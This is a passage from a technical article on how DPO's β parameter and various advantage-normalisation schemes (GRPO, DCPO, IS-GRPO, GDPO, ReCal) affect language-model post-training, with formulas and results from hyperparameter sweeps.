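| Final KL divergence per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |

The policy that had drifted three times as far was much worse at chat, but the loss did not reflect this. The loss curves coincide because the run with the larger β reduces its loss faster at first, then slows as it fits its preference pairs, while the other catches up. The curves don't always coincide. On HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset, validation losses differed by up to 0.03 between a similar pair of runs.

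### A loss without the factor in front

Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract log 2 from the DPO loss and divide by β:

$$L_{\text{norm}}=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2},\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{norm}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The gradient now starts at −½ for every β, and β only determines how quickly it shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. Subtracting log 2 makes the loss start at zero and removes a constant $(\log2)/\beta$ that would otherwise grow without limit as β approaches 0. In that limit, the loss approaches $-\Delta/2$, whose gradient is −½ at any margin, so nothing in the loss itself stops the margin from growing. In Kruzhilov's runs, training with β = 0 was less stable than with any positive value.

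If training again stops at a fixed tolerance, the final margin is $\frac1\beta\log\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$, which has no dead zone and no peak. The loss curves also become easier to interpret. In a single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final training losses were −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02, whereas the two DPO curves had overlapped.

For any fixed positive β, the normalised loss is the DPO loss shifted by a constant and divided by β, so the same parameters minimise both. With SGD, the individual updates also match if the learning rate for the normalised loss is β times the DPO learning rate. Kruzhilov checked this on HelpSteer3 with eight pairs of runs and found length-corrected win rates of 54.7% for DPO and 55.5% for the normalised loss, a difference well within the noise.

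A practitioner can therefore keep the DPO loss and raise the learning rate tenfold whenever β falls tenfold. This restores the initial step size, but the loss curves remain hard to compare, and someone sweeping β alone can easily forget the adjustment, which the normalised loss makes automatically.

### What AdamW cancels and what it leaves

Most DPO training uses AdamW, which cancels the β that multiplies the gradient, as it would any constant factor. The β inside the logistic function remains, so preference pairs still contribute to the gradient for longer when β is smaller. The usual interpretation of β is therefore more accurate with AdamW than with SGD.

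The cancellation fails when β is small enough to make the gradients comparable to AdamW's constant δ. Kruzhilov uses logged gradient norms to estimate the β at which δ halves the step. For the Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback, this β was $6.5\times10^{-7}$ at the start of training and $4.4\times10^{-8}$ at the end, when gradients were larger. For a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on HH-RLHF, it was $1.1\times10^{-5}$ at the start. At nine times these values, δ reduces the step by 10%.

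The AdamW runs agree with the estimate in direction. With a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ on UltraFeedback, policies trained with $β$ of $10^{-6}$ or less stayed close to the reference model, while one trained with $β = 0.001$ clearly learned. However, the estimate may be too low. It implies that at $β = 10^{-6}$ the first steps were still about 60% of their normal length, which would not explain why the policy hardly moved. The estimate uses a root-mean-square gradient, and many individual parameters have much smaller gradients.

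Gradient-norm clipping can also make the β in front of the gradient matter under AdamW. In Kruzhilov's measurements, the first gradient's norm was about 125β on HelpSteer3 and 89β on UltraFeedback, so a threshold of 1.0 would start clipping at a β of about 0.01. At β = 0.001, clipping would not affect the first updates. At β = 0.1, it would shrink their gradients by a factor of about ten, giving early batches equal influence regardless of their original gradient norms. Clipping would begin at a different β in full fine-tuning, where more parameters contribute to the norm.

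The factor also matters if the loss has a second term, just as the scale of advantages matters when there is a separate KL penalty. DPO losses often include the negative log-likelihood of the preferred answer to keep that answer from becoming less probable. Doubling β halves this term's relative weight. Switching to the normalised loss also changes the balance, and dividing the second term's weight by β restores it.

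### The same parameter in related losses

Several successors to DPO also have a parameter called β, but it affects the gradient differently. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) pulls the margin towards a fixed target. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) has no reference model. It uses $m$, the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, and a target γ. β-DPO adjusts β during training according to the quality and difficulty of the pairs. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) trains on single answers labelled good or bad. The table follows Kruzhilov's formulas, with $h$ for an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, $z$ for a baseline and $w$ for the weight of good answers.

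| Method | Loss | Gradient with respect to the margin | Size when Δ or $h-z$ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ | $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ | $\beta/2$ |
| Normalised DPO | $\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}2$ | $-\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ | $1/2$ |
| IPO | $\big(\Delta-\frac1{2\beta}\big)^2$ | $2\big(\Delta-\frac1{2\beta}\big)$ | $1/\beta$ |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m-\gamma)$ | $-\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta m)$, with respect to $m$ | Depends on $m$ and γ |
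| β-DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta_t\Delta)$, with changing $\beta_t$ | $-\beta_t\,\sigma(-\beta_t\Delta)$ | $\beta_t/2$ |
| KTO, good answer | $-w\log\sigma(\beta(h-z))$ | $-w\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(h-z))$, with respect to $h$ | $w\beta/2$ |

The KTO row shows Kruzhilov's version of the loss. The original loss uses the logistic function without the logarithm, so its gradient has a different shape but is still multiplied by β.

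In IPO, dividing β by ten makes the first gradient ten times larger, because the target $1/(2\beta)$ is ten times further away. Under SGD, a small β therefore risks steps that are too long, rather than too short as in DPO.

In SimPO, changing β also changes the target margin. A pair's gradient has fallen to half its maximum when $m=\gamma/\beta$, so doubling β with γ fixed halves the margin the pair has to reach. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why β and γ are hard to set and replaces them with a single parameter, which practitioners can determine from the distribution of reward gaps before training.

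In β-DPO, the factor β that multiplies the gradient changes during training. AdamW cannot fully cancel a changing factor, so raising β for some batches also gives them more influence. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares β-DPO with plain DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where β-DPO's answers won 57.6% of the time. With 224 prompts, the margin of error is about 6.5 points, and the comparison used one seed. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the changed step sizes.

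### Are common values of β affected?

DPO recipes that sum log-probabilities over an answer mostly use a β between 0.01 and 0.3. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) sweeps exactly this range on three models, and *Pre-DPO* (2025) searches from 0.005 to 1.0. All of these values lie above the peak in Kruzhilov's SGD sweep, and above that peak a smaller β does mean more drift. They are also far above the range in which AdamW's constant matters, so the dead zone is not a practical concern with AdamW. It could be one with SGD, because a lower learning rate moves the peak to a higher β and could bring it into the common range.

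Some recipes use β values that look hundreds of times larger. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives a β of 5 for all its DPO runs, but the loss divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length. If both answers have 500 tokens, this equals ordinary DPO with β = 0.01. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reuses this DPO set-up with β = 5, alongside SimPO with β = 2 and IPO with β = 0.1. These three values are in different units, so they can't be compared to tell which method keeps the policy closest to its starting point.

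Dividing by length also makes the effective β differ between pairs. For two reasoning answers of 5,000 tokens each, Olmo 3's setting corresponds to β = 0.001, which is below the value where the SGD sweep peaked. AdamW cancels the small overall factor but not the difference between pairs, so until the pairs begin to settle, a change to one token's log-probability counts a tenth as much in a 5,000-token answer as in a 500-token one.

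### Sweeps of β and the learning rate

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran the largest of the recent sweeps. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using AdamW and a clipping threshold of 1.0, and tested each trained model on four chat benchmarks and seven with fixed answers. At 4 billion parameters, the best of 16 settings was 295 Elo points ahead of the worst, so it would win about 85% of direct comparisons. DPO's gain over the starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before training.

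The table shows the settings with the best average score over the 11 benchmarks, from a grid of nine that all sizes shared. Dolci is a set of about 259,000 comparisons from the Olmo project. The last column shows the drop in performance from using Dolci's best setting on UltraFeedback, scaled so that 0 means it was also the best of the nine there and 1 means it was the worst.

| Model size | Dolci: learning rate, β | UltraFeedback: learning rate, β | Loss from transfer |
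|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | $2\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | $1\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14B | $1\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | 1.00 |

The grid covered β from 0.01 to 0.04, so the true optima may lie outside it. The UltraFeedback runs had only 469 updates, compared with 2,031 on Dolci, which may partly explain why they did better with a high learning rate. Each setting had one training seed, so small differences in rank mean little, but a change from best to worst at two model sizes is harder to attribute to chance.

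Mahadik and colleagues also tested whether validation loss can be used to choose the settings. On average, the setting with the lowest loss was about halfway between the best and the worst on the benchmarks. Kruzhilov's objection to comparing losses across β explains only part of this poor result. When they ranked learning rates separately within each β, the correlation between a lower loss and a better average score still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model's size. Normalising the loss would therefore make it comparable across β, but a lower loss would still not reliably mean a better model. The share of pairs that the policy ranks correctly, which also does not depend on β, predicted the scores well for the two smallest models and poorly for the rest.

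The effect of β also varies across smaller studies. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to recognise paraphrases and found accuracies of 89.72%, 89.75% and 89.69% for β of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. These differences are smaller than the test's sampling error. The model had already learned the task from the same labels, and the loss as they write it has no reference model, so this is weak evidence about drift in ordinary DPO. In *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026), a larger β at a fixed learning rate made a model edit molecules less, as expected above the peak.

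*GroupDPO* (2026), which extends DPO to groups of answers, shows that β can affect a run's final result more than its best result. It includes a sweep of β on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, with a likelihood term of weight 1 added to the loss.

| β | Average maths score at an earlier checkpoint | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 | 46.5 |
| 5 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| 10 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
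| 15 | 51.1 | 49.6 |

The earlier scores hardly differ between runs, but scores later fell further in the runs with a small β. With a small β, the loss on each pair takes longer to level off, so the updates continue after they have stopped helping. Without the likelihood term, the run with β = 2 ended with a score of zero. The sweep can't fully separate the two roles of β, because raising it from 2 to 15 also cut the relative weight of the likelihood term to less than a seventh of its value at β = 2.

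Open model reports differ in what they tune. The Olmo 3 team kept β at 5 and varied the learning rate and the amount of data. Performance rose to a peak and then fell, and the location of the peak depended on the task. They chose a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for the 7-billion-parameter model that answers directly and $8\times10^{-8}$ for the one that reasons first. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on open multimodal models, reports sweeps of β, the learning rate and the batch size for both ordinary and length-normalised DPO.

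*Pre-DPO* searches in two stages, which takes less compute. It first varies β at a learning rate of $6\times10^{-7}$, then tries other learning rates for the two best settings. This is reasonable with AdamW, where changing β barely alters the first steps, but it can miss good combinations of β and learning rate. At a low learning rate, βΔ may stay so small that all values of β give nearly the same updates, while at a higher rate β determines how far the policy moves. With SGD and the standard loss, the first stage would mostly compare step sizes.

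Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching β and the learning rate together for each model and dataset, and stopping weak runs early. After 30% of training on Dolci, the ranking of settings already correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. For the 4-billion-parameter model, choosing at that point would have found the best setting. Copying the best setting from the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have given the worst, or very nearly the worst, of the nine settings tried on both models.

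## Other ways to keep the signal well scaled

In DPO, practitioners choose the scale β by hand. They can do the same with the multiplier in reinforcement learning, instead of computing it from the standard deviation of a group or batch. In this section, σ again means a standard deviation.

| Method | What sets the scale | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor | A constant | Near-ties that division magnifies | The constant suits only one reward scale |
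| Floor | The group's σ, or a minimum if σ is smaller | Near-ties | The minimum needs tuning for each reward |
| Percentile range | The gap between high and low rewards | Outliers that inflate σ | Outliers' own advantages have no limit |
| Prompt history | All answers to the prompt so far | Silent groups | Old answers describe an old policy |
| Group mean | The group's mean reward | Weak signal from hard prompts | The reward needs a meaningful zero |
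| Sampling by spread | Each prompt's σ, which decides how often training uses it | Answers wasted on silent groups | Estimates of σ go out of date |
| Separate standardisation | Each reward's own σ | One reward drowning out another | Near-ties in any single reward |

### A fixed factor

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained models on instruction following, writing and decision support. A language model graded each answer against a checklist written for the prompt and also gave an overall score, while programs checked explicit requirements such as length. The team averaged these into a reward between 0 and 1 and computed the advantage as

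$$A_i=6\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean. Multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing by 0.167, so the rule matches GRPO only in groups whose σ is 0.167. In a near-tied group with σ = 0.02, a typical advantage is 0.12 instead of 1, and in a group with σ = 0.3 it is 1.8. Weng and colleagues wanted to avoid unstable rescaling in near-tied groups while keeping advantages about as large as GRPO's.

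They trained with Adam, which cancels most of the factor of 6. But their loss also includes a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Because of the factor of 6, this is equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.00017 with the raw rewards. Copying only the factor or only the coefficient therefore changes the balance between the rewards and the penalty.

A fixed scaling constant can't adjust when the reward's spread changes. Weng and colleagues reduced the weight of the overall score from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. If the three parts of the reward vary independently and equally, this raises σ by about 22% on prompts that have programmatic checks. Adam can compensate for such a slow change, especially with the team's $\beta_2$ of 0.98, which averages over only about 50 updates.

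Training raised the average score on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points for the four models tested. All the models in the main results use the fixed factor, so these gains show that the recipe works but not that it beats GRPO's division. Weng and colleagues say that a separate analysis supports dropping the division.

### Floors and percentile ranges

A floor keeps the division but limits how much it can magnify a near-tie:

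$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\max(\sigma,\ \sigma_{\min})}$$

With $\sigma_{\min}=0.5$, the best answer in the earlier near-tied group of learned scores (3.01, 3.00, 2.99, 3.00) gets an advantage of 0.02 instead of 1.41, and the other group (5, 3, 1, 3) is unaffected. A floor is of little use for rewards of 0 and 1 in groups of eight. Any nonzero σ is then between 0.33 and 0.5, so a floor below 0.33 has no effect, and a floor of 0.5 makes the divisor constant.

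*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* recommends either using raw advantages or setting a floor on the standard deviation when there are few samples. Its main experiments compare only raw and fully standardised advantages, so they support avoiding full standardisation but don't test the floor.

Percentile scaling comes from DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to play games and control simulated bodies by practising inside its own learned model of the task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the DreamerV3 paper, lists it among the techniques that make the algorithm robust. It measures the gap between the 95th and 5th percentiles of the returns (the sums of future rewards) in each batch and keeps a moving average $S$:

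$$S\leftarrow 0.99\,S+0.01\,\big(P_{95}-P_5\big),\qquad \text{divisor}=\max(1,\,S)$$

*Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) used these settings. The limit of 1 is a floor, and *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the versions with and without it as separate methods.

Percentile scaling helps when some batches contain outliers and others don't. Suppose a batch of 100 scores normally has σ = 1, but one batch contains an exploit that scores 30. That batch's standard deviation rises to about 3.2, so standardising shrinks the other 99 advantages to about a third of their usual size. The percentile range stays near 3.3, so percentile scaling leaves them about the same size as usual. Within the batch, both methods divide every advantage by the same number, so neither reduces the exploit relative to the other answers. Percentile scaling also sets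 no limit on the exploit's advantage, whereas standardising limits it to $\sqrt{99}\approx9.9$ in a batch of 100, so a run with percentile scaling still needs a cap on rewards or advantages.

With rewards of 0 and 1, DreamerV3's rule has no effect because the percentile range is never more than 1, so the divisor is always 1. The rule matters for learned scores, but whether their range exceeds 1 depends on the reward model's arbitrary unit.

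*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tests DreamerV3's techniques in PPO on 57 Atari games and 35 control tasks. On Atari, percentile scaling helped slightly when rewards kept their original, very different sizes, and hurt slightly when the researchers capped each reward at 1. The full set of techniques did not beat this simple capping. On the control tasks, adding only percentile scaling to PPO did not help, but removing it from the full set hurt performance.

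Two practical details from this study apply to language models too. When the moving average changed too quickly, returns on the control tasks could fall to zero, so Sullivan and colleagues raised the decay rate from 0.99 to 0.995, and to 0.999 on Atari. They also found that percentile scaling worked best with PPO's usual standardisation of advantages. The order matters because standardising last would cancel the percentile factor.

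### Remembering a prompt's earlier answers

A group of eight samples gives a poor estimate of the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, but training usually returns to the same prompt, so earlier rewards can improve the estimate. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on image generators, kept a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. *DCPO* similarly combines a prompt's earlier statistics with those of the current group when training language models.

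On the $i$-th visit to a prompt, let $A_{\text{new}}$ be GRPO's advantage and $A_{\text{total}}$ the advantage standardised with all the answers to that prompt so far, including the current ones. DCPO computes two mixtures,

$$\frac{i-1}{i}A_{\text{new}}+\frac1i A_{\text{total}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1i A_{\text{new}}+\frac{i-1}{i}A_{\text{total}}$$

and uses whichever is closer to zero. The table shows a third visit to a prompt on which the policy previously answered 8 of 16 attempts correctly.

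| Current group | GRPO: correct, wrong | DCPO: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 correct | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.51, −1.74 |
| 8 of 8 correct | 0, – | 0.24, – |

DCPO reduces the extreme advantage of the lone wrong answer. It also gives the all-correct group a nonzero advantage, because eight correct answers are better than the earlier results on this prompt. When all answers in a group get the same reward, the advantage is $A_{\text{total}}/i$, where $i$ is the number of times the prompt has been visited, so it shrinks with repeated visits.

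However, the record lags behind the policy. If the success rate has risen from 50% to 90%, the historical mean is too low, so the answers' advantages are positive on average. As with a batch mean, this offset cancels over many samples but adds noise in a group of eight. The method also needs several passes over the data, because a prompt has no history on the first pass.

Across four models trained on maths with verifiable rewards, 71.8% of answers had a nonzero advantage with DCPO, compared with 43.8% with GRPO. Most of the remaining answers were to problems that the model had always solved or always failed, so their past rewards didn't vary either. DAPO, which replaces groups whose answers all get the same reward with new ones, generated three to five times as many answers as DCPO for the same number of updates.

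Accuracy rose proportionately less than the number of answers with a signal. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the full method averaged 45.2% over three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem, against 41.6% for GRPO and 42.4% for DAPO. The full method also changes the ratio clipping and the way the loss averages over answers. When the researchers changed only the standardisation, GRPO improved to nearly DAPO's level. Since DAPO scored only 0.8 points higher than GRPO, most of the full method's 3.6-point gain over GRPO probably comes from the other two changes.

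### Dividing by the group's mean

For rewards of 0 and 1, a practitioner can divide the centred rewards by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, a correct answer gets an advantage of $(1-p)/p$ and a wrong one gets −1. In a very large group, the prompt's expected gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{p}=\nabla\log p$$

so training maximises the average logarithm of the success rate. GRPO's arcsine objective gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy prompts, whereas the logarithm favours only the hard ones.

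| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantages: correct, wrong | Prompt's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, −1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 1, −1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.14, −1 | 0.125 |

The coefficient is $1-p$, which has the same shape as the safe step size that Suk and Duan derived.

Small groups weaken the effect because a group without a correct answer has a mean of zero and provides no signal. Averaged over groups of $G$ answers, the weight on a small gain in $p$ is $(1-(1-p)^{G-1})/p$ instead of $1/p$. With eight answers, this is 6.0 at a success rate of 5% and 2.0 at 50%, so the harder prompt gets about three times the weight. With very large groups, it would get ten times the weight.

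Dividing by the mean gives a lone correct answer a multiplier of 7 in a group of 8 and 63 in a group of 64. If the checker wrongly accepts one answer in a group of failures, the update strongly reinforces that mistake. Dividing by the mean also makes no sense for learned scores, because their zero is arbitrary. Adding a constant to all the scores would change the advantages, and a negative mean would reverse their signs.

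### Sampling prompts by their reward spread

IS-GRPO (importance-sampling GRPO), from Ge and colleagues, keeps GRPO's division but changes how often each prompt appears. At every step it does the following:

1. It selects prompt $i$ with probability $\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards under the current policy.
2. It computes the gradient $\nabla J_i$ of that prompt's success rate and divides it by $2\sigma_i$.
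3. It takes a step in the resulting direction.

The selection probability cancels the division. With $\bar\sigma$ for the average of $\sigma_i$ over all $n$ prompts, the expected step direction is

$$\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i}{n\bar\sigma}\cdot\frac{\nabla J_i}{2\sigma_i}=\frac{\nabla J}{2\bar\sigma}$$

where $J$ is the average success rate. The method therefore has no difficulty bias on average, yet it spends few samples on prompts that the policy always solves or always fails.

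Ge and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee that, unlike their main result for GRPO, does not assume that training on one prompt leaves the others unchanged. It bounds the size of the remaining gradient with two terms. IS-GRPO multiplies the first term, relative to plain policy gradient, by the average of $2\bar\sigma$ over the run. This factor had reached 0.38 by the end of a run with a 7-billion-parameter model. The second term was similar for both methods. The first term shrinks by the same factor as the expected step length grows, so AdamW may cancel part of this advantage.

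The true $\sigma_i$ are unknown, and estimating them for every prompt at every step would take too much compute, so the method keeps a running estimate $s_i$ for each prompt. The estimate starts at 0.5, the largest possible value, and each time training uses the prompt, it moves a tenth of the way towards the standard deviation of the latest group's rewards. The division still uses the current group's standard deviation, so it cancels the selection probability only approximately. A low estimate can also be hard to correct, because a prompt that has become solvable must be drawn again before its estimate can rise.

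The three ordinary ways of dividing tied in the 7-billion-parameter test. Over the last three evaluations, IS-GRPO averaged 87.1% on the 256 training problems, 1.0 point ahead of the version without division and 1.2 ahead of standard GRPO. At the final evaluation it scored 88.7%, followed by standard GRPO at 87.1%. With three seeds per method, the one-point lead is about two standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level. The test also favours IS-GRPO, because the model could solve most of the problems from the start and the other methods kept generating answers to them.

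After 50 steps, IS-GRPO was 3.5 points ahead of the version without division. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the method no longer drawing solved prompts, but their update rule is too slow to stop drawing them within 50 steps. With 16 prompts per step, training had used each prompt about three times on average. Three all-correct groups lower the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.36, so training would still draw a solved prompt at least 70% as often as an unsolved one. The standard deviation between seeds at step 50 was 2.3 points, so chance may explain much of the early lead. Their explanation fits the later lead better, because training had used the prompts far more often by then.

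### Adding several rewards together

Many recipes reward more than one quality, such as correctness and formatting, and usually apply GRPO to the sum of the rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this can discard information. Suppose two answers to a prompt can each earn two rewards of 0 or 1. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −1 and 1 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better answer earns both rewards in the second case and only one in the first.

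Adding rewards also lets the one with the largest spread dominate. Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Here are four possible answers:

| Correctness | Format | Sum | GRPO's advantage | Each reward standardised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.82 | 0 |
| −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.82 | 0 |
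| −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.15 | −2 |

The format reward accounts for only 3% of the variance of the sum. This weighting follows from the ranges of the two rewards, whether or not anyone intended it.

Changing the weight on one reward can't reliably correct this under GRPO. If all the answers in a group are correct and only their lengths differ, their total rewards differ only because of the length reward. Halving that reward's weight halves both the centred totals and their standard deviation, so the advantages don't change.

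### GDPO

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) standardises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i=\sum_m w_m\,\frac{r_i^{(m)}-\operatorname{mean}(r^{(m)})}{\operatorname{std}(r^{(m)})}$$

Here $r_i^{(m)}$ is answer $i$'s value for reward $m$, and the means and standard deviations are taken over the group. GDPO applies the weights $w_m$ after the division, so the division can't cancel them. It then standardises the sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the advantages. In the team's tests, training sometimes failed to converge without this step.

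The last column of the table shows that format now counts as much as correctness, so a correct call in the wrong format scores no better than a wrong call in the right format. This is a drawback if the two shouldn't count equally, and the practitioner then has to set unequal weights. Standardising each reward separately also exposes every reward to the near-tie problem. A learned style score that hardly differs between answers would add little to a plain sum, but here it gets full weight.

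GDPO gives no training signal when there are two equally weighted rewards of 0 or 1 and every answer in the group totals 1. The second reward is then 1 minus the first, so the standardised values are opposites and add up to zero. Unequal weights or a third reward can change this. Liu and colleagues argue that GDPO also recovers a signal from some groups with equal totals, but their example is one of these zero-signal cases. Its three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other.

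The tool-calling experiment used 4,000 training examples, four answers per prompt and 100 steps. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
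| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation distinguishes a group with totals of 0 and 1 from one with totals of 0 and 2, but here it left the model unable to produce the format at all. The reason may be that some groups then count much more than others. It can't be the relative weight of the two rewards within a group, because dividing their sum doesn't change that. If all the answers in a group are equally correct and half have the right format, the centred rewards are ±0.5. If half the calls are fully right, half are fully wrong, and the format doesn't vary, they are ±3. The division scales both to ±1, but without it the group that differs only in format counts a sixth as much as the other. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

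They also trained three models on maths, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each model was tested on five benchmarks. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one, and it exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. Its largest lead over GRPO in accuracy was on AIME with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where it scored 29.4% and GRPO scored 23.1%. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mostly avoided the loss of accuracy that came with shortening the answers under GRPO.

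Changing the weights had less effect than changing the reward itself. With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly affected how often answers exceeded the length limit, even under GDPO. The team then gave the length reward only to correct answers. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the same change, GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of its answers were over the limit.

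On coding tasks with two rewards, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

### ReCal's variance-aware weights

Standardising every reward within its group gives prompts whose rewards vary little almost as much weight as prompts whose rewards vary a lot. Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026) restore some of this difference in weight in *ReCal*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by consulting six other language models. Its five rewards covered the answer, the information obtained, the format, the number of consultations and a balanced use of the six models. The last four counted only if the answer was good enough.

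ReCal standardises each reward within the group and adds the results with weights, as GDPO does. It then multiplies the group's advantages by

$$\tau=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{group}}}{\bar\sigma},\ \tau_{\min},\ \tau_{\max}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\text{group}}$ is the standard deviation of the group's total rewards and $\bar\sigma$ is the batch average of that quantity. Finally, it standardises the advantages separately for each dataset, so that a dataset with larger or more variable rewards doesn't dominate.

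With a single reward and no clipping, the multiplier would simply undo GRPO's division:

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{group}}}{\bar\sigma}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_{\text{group}}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\bar\sigma}$$

This is ordinary centring with a scale shared by the whole batch. ReCal's weights add something new only when there are several rewards, because they separate the balance between rewards from the balance between prompts. They don't completely remove the near-tie problem. If a group's answers differ greatly in correctness but hardly at all in another reward, the group gets a high weight, which also applies to the meaningless differences in the other reward.

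Like ReCal, IS-GRPO gives more influence to prompts with more spread. It does this before generating the answers, which saves computation. ReCal generates the answers first and then gives some groups less weight, which avoids relying on out-of-date estimates.

Yu and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question-answering datasets.

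| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.1% |
| Without variance-aware weights and dataset standardisation | 45.6% |
| Without separate standardisation of the rewards | 43.0% |
| Router-R1, an earlier method | 41.4% |

Standardising the rewards separately added 5.1 points, and the two later steps together added 2.5. The smaller gain is uncertain because each average has a sampling error of about one point, with most datasets contributing 500 questions and one only 125. The comparison also doesn't show how much of that gain came from the variance-aware weights and how much from the dataset standardisation.

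### Settings in training libraries

GDPO has implementations for three training libraries, TRL, verl and NeMo-RL. Runs that use the same library can scale their advantages differently. Ge and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues all used verl, but their methods include dividing by a group's standard deviation, dividing by a batch's, not dividing at all, standardising each reward separately and using variance-aware weights. Weng and colleagues used verl and another library, slime, but switched off the division and used the factor of 6 instead.

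To reproduce a run, a practitioner therefore needs the advantage formula as well as the algorithm's name and the library version. Weng and colleagues' list of settings is a useful example because it includes the advantage multiplier and whether standard-deviation normalisation was on, along with the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the clipping limits.
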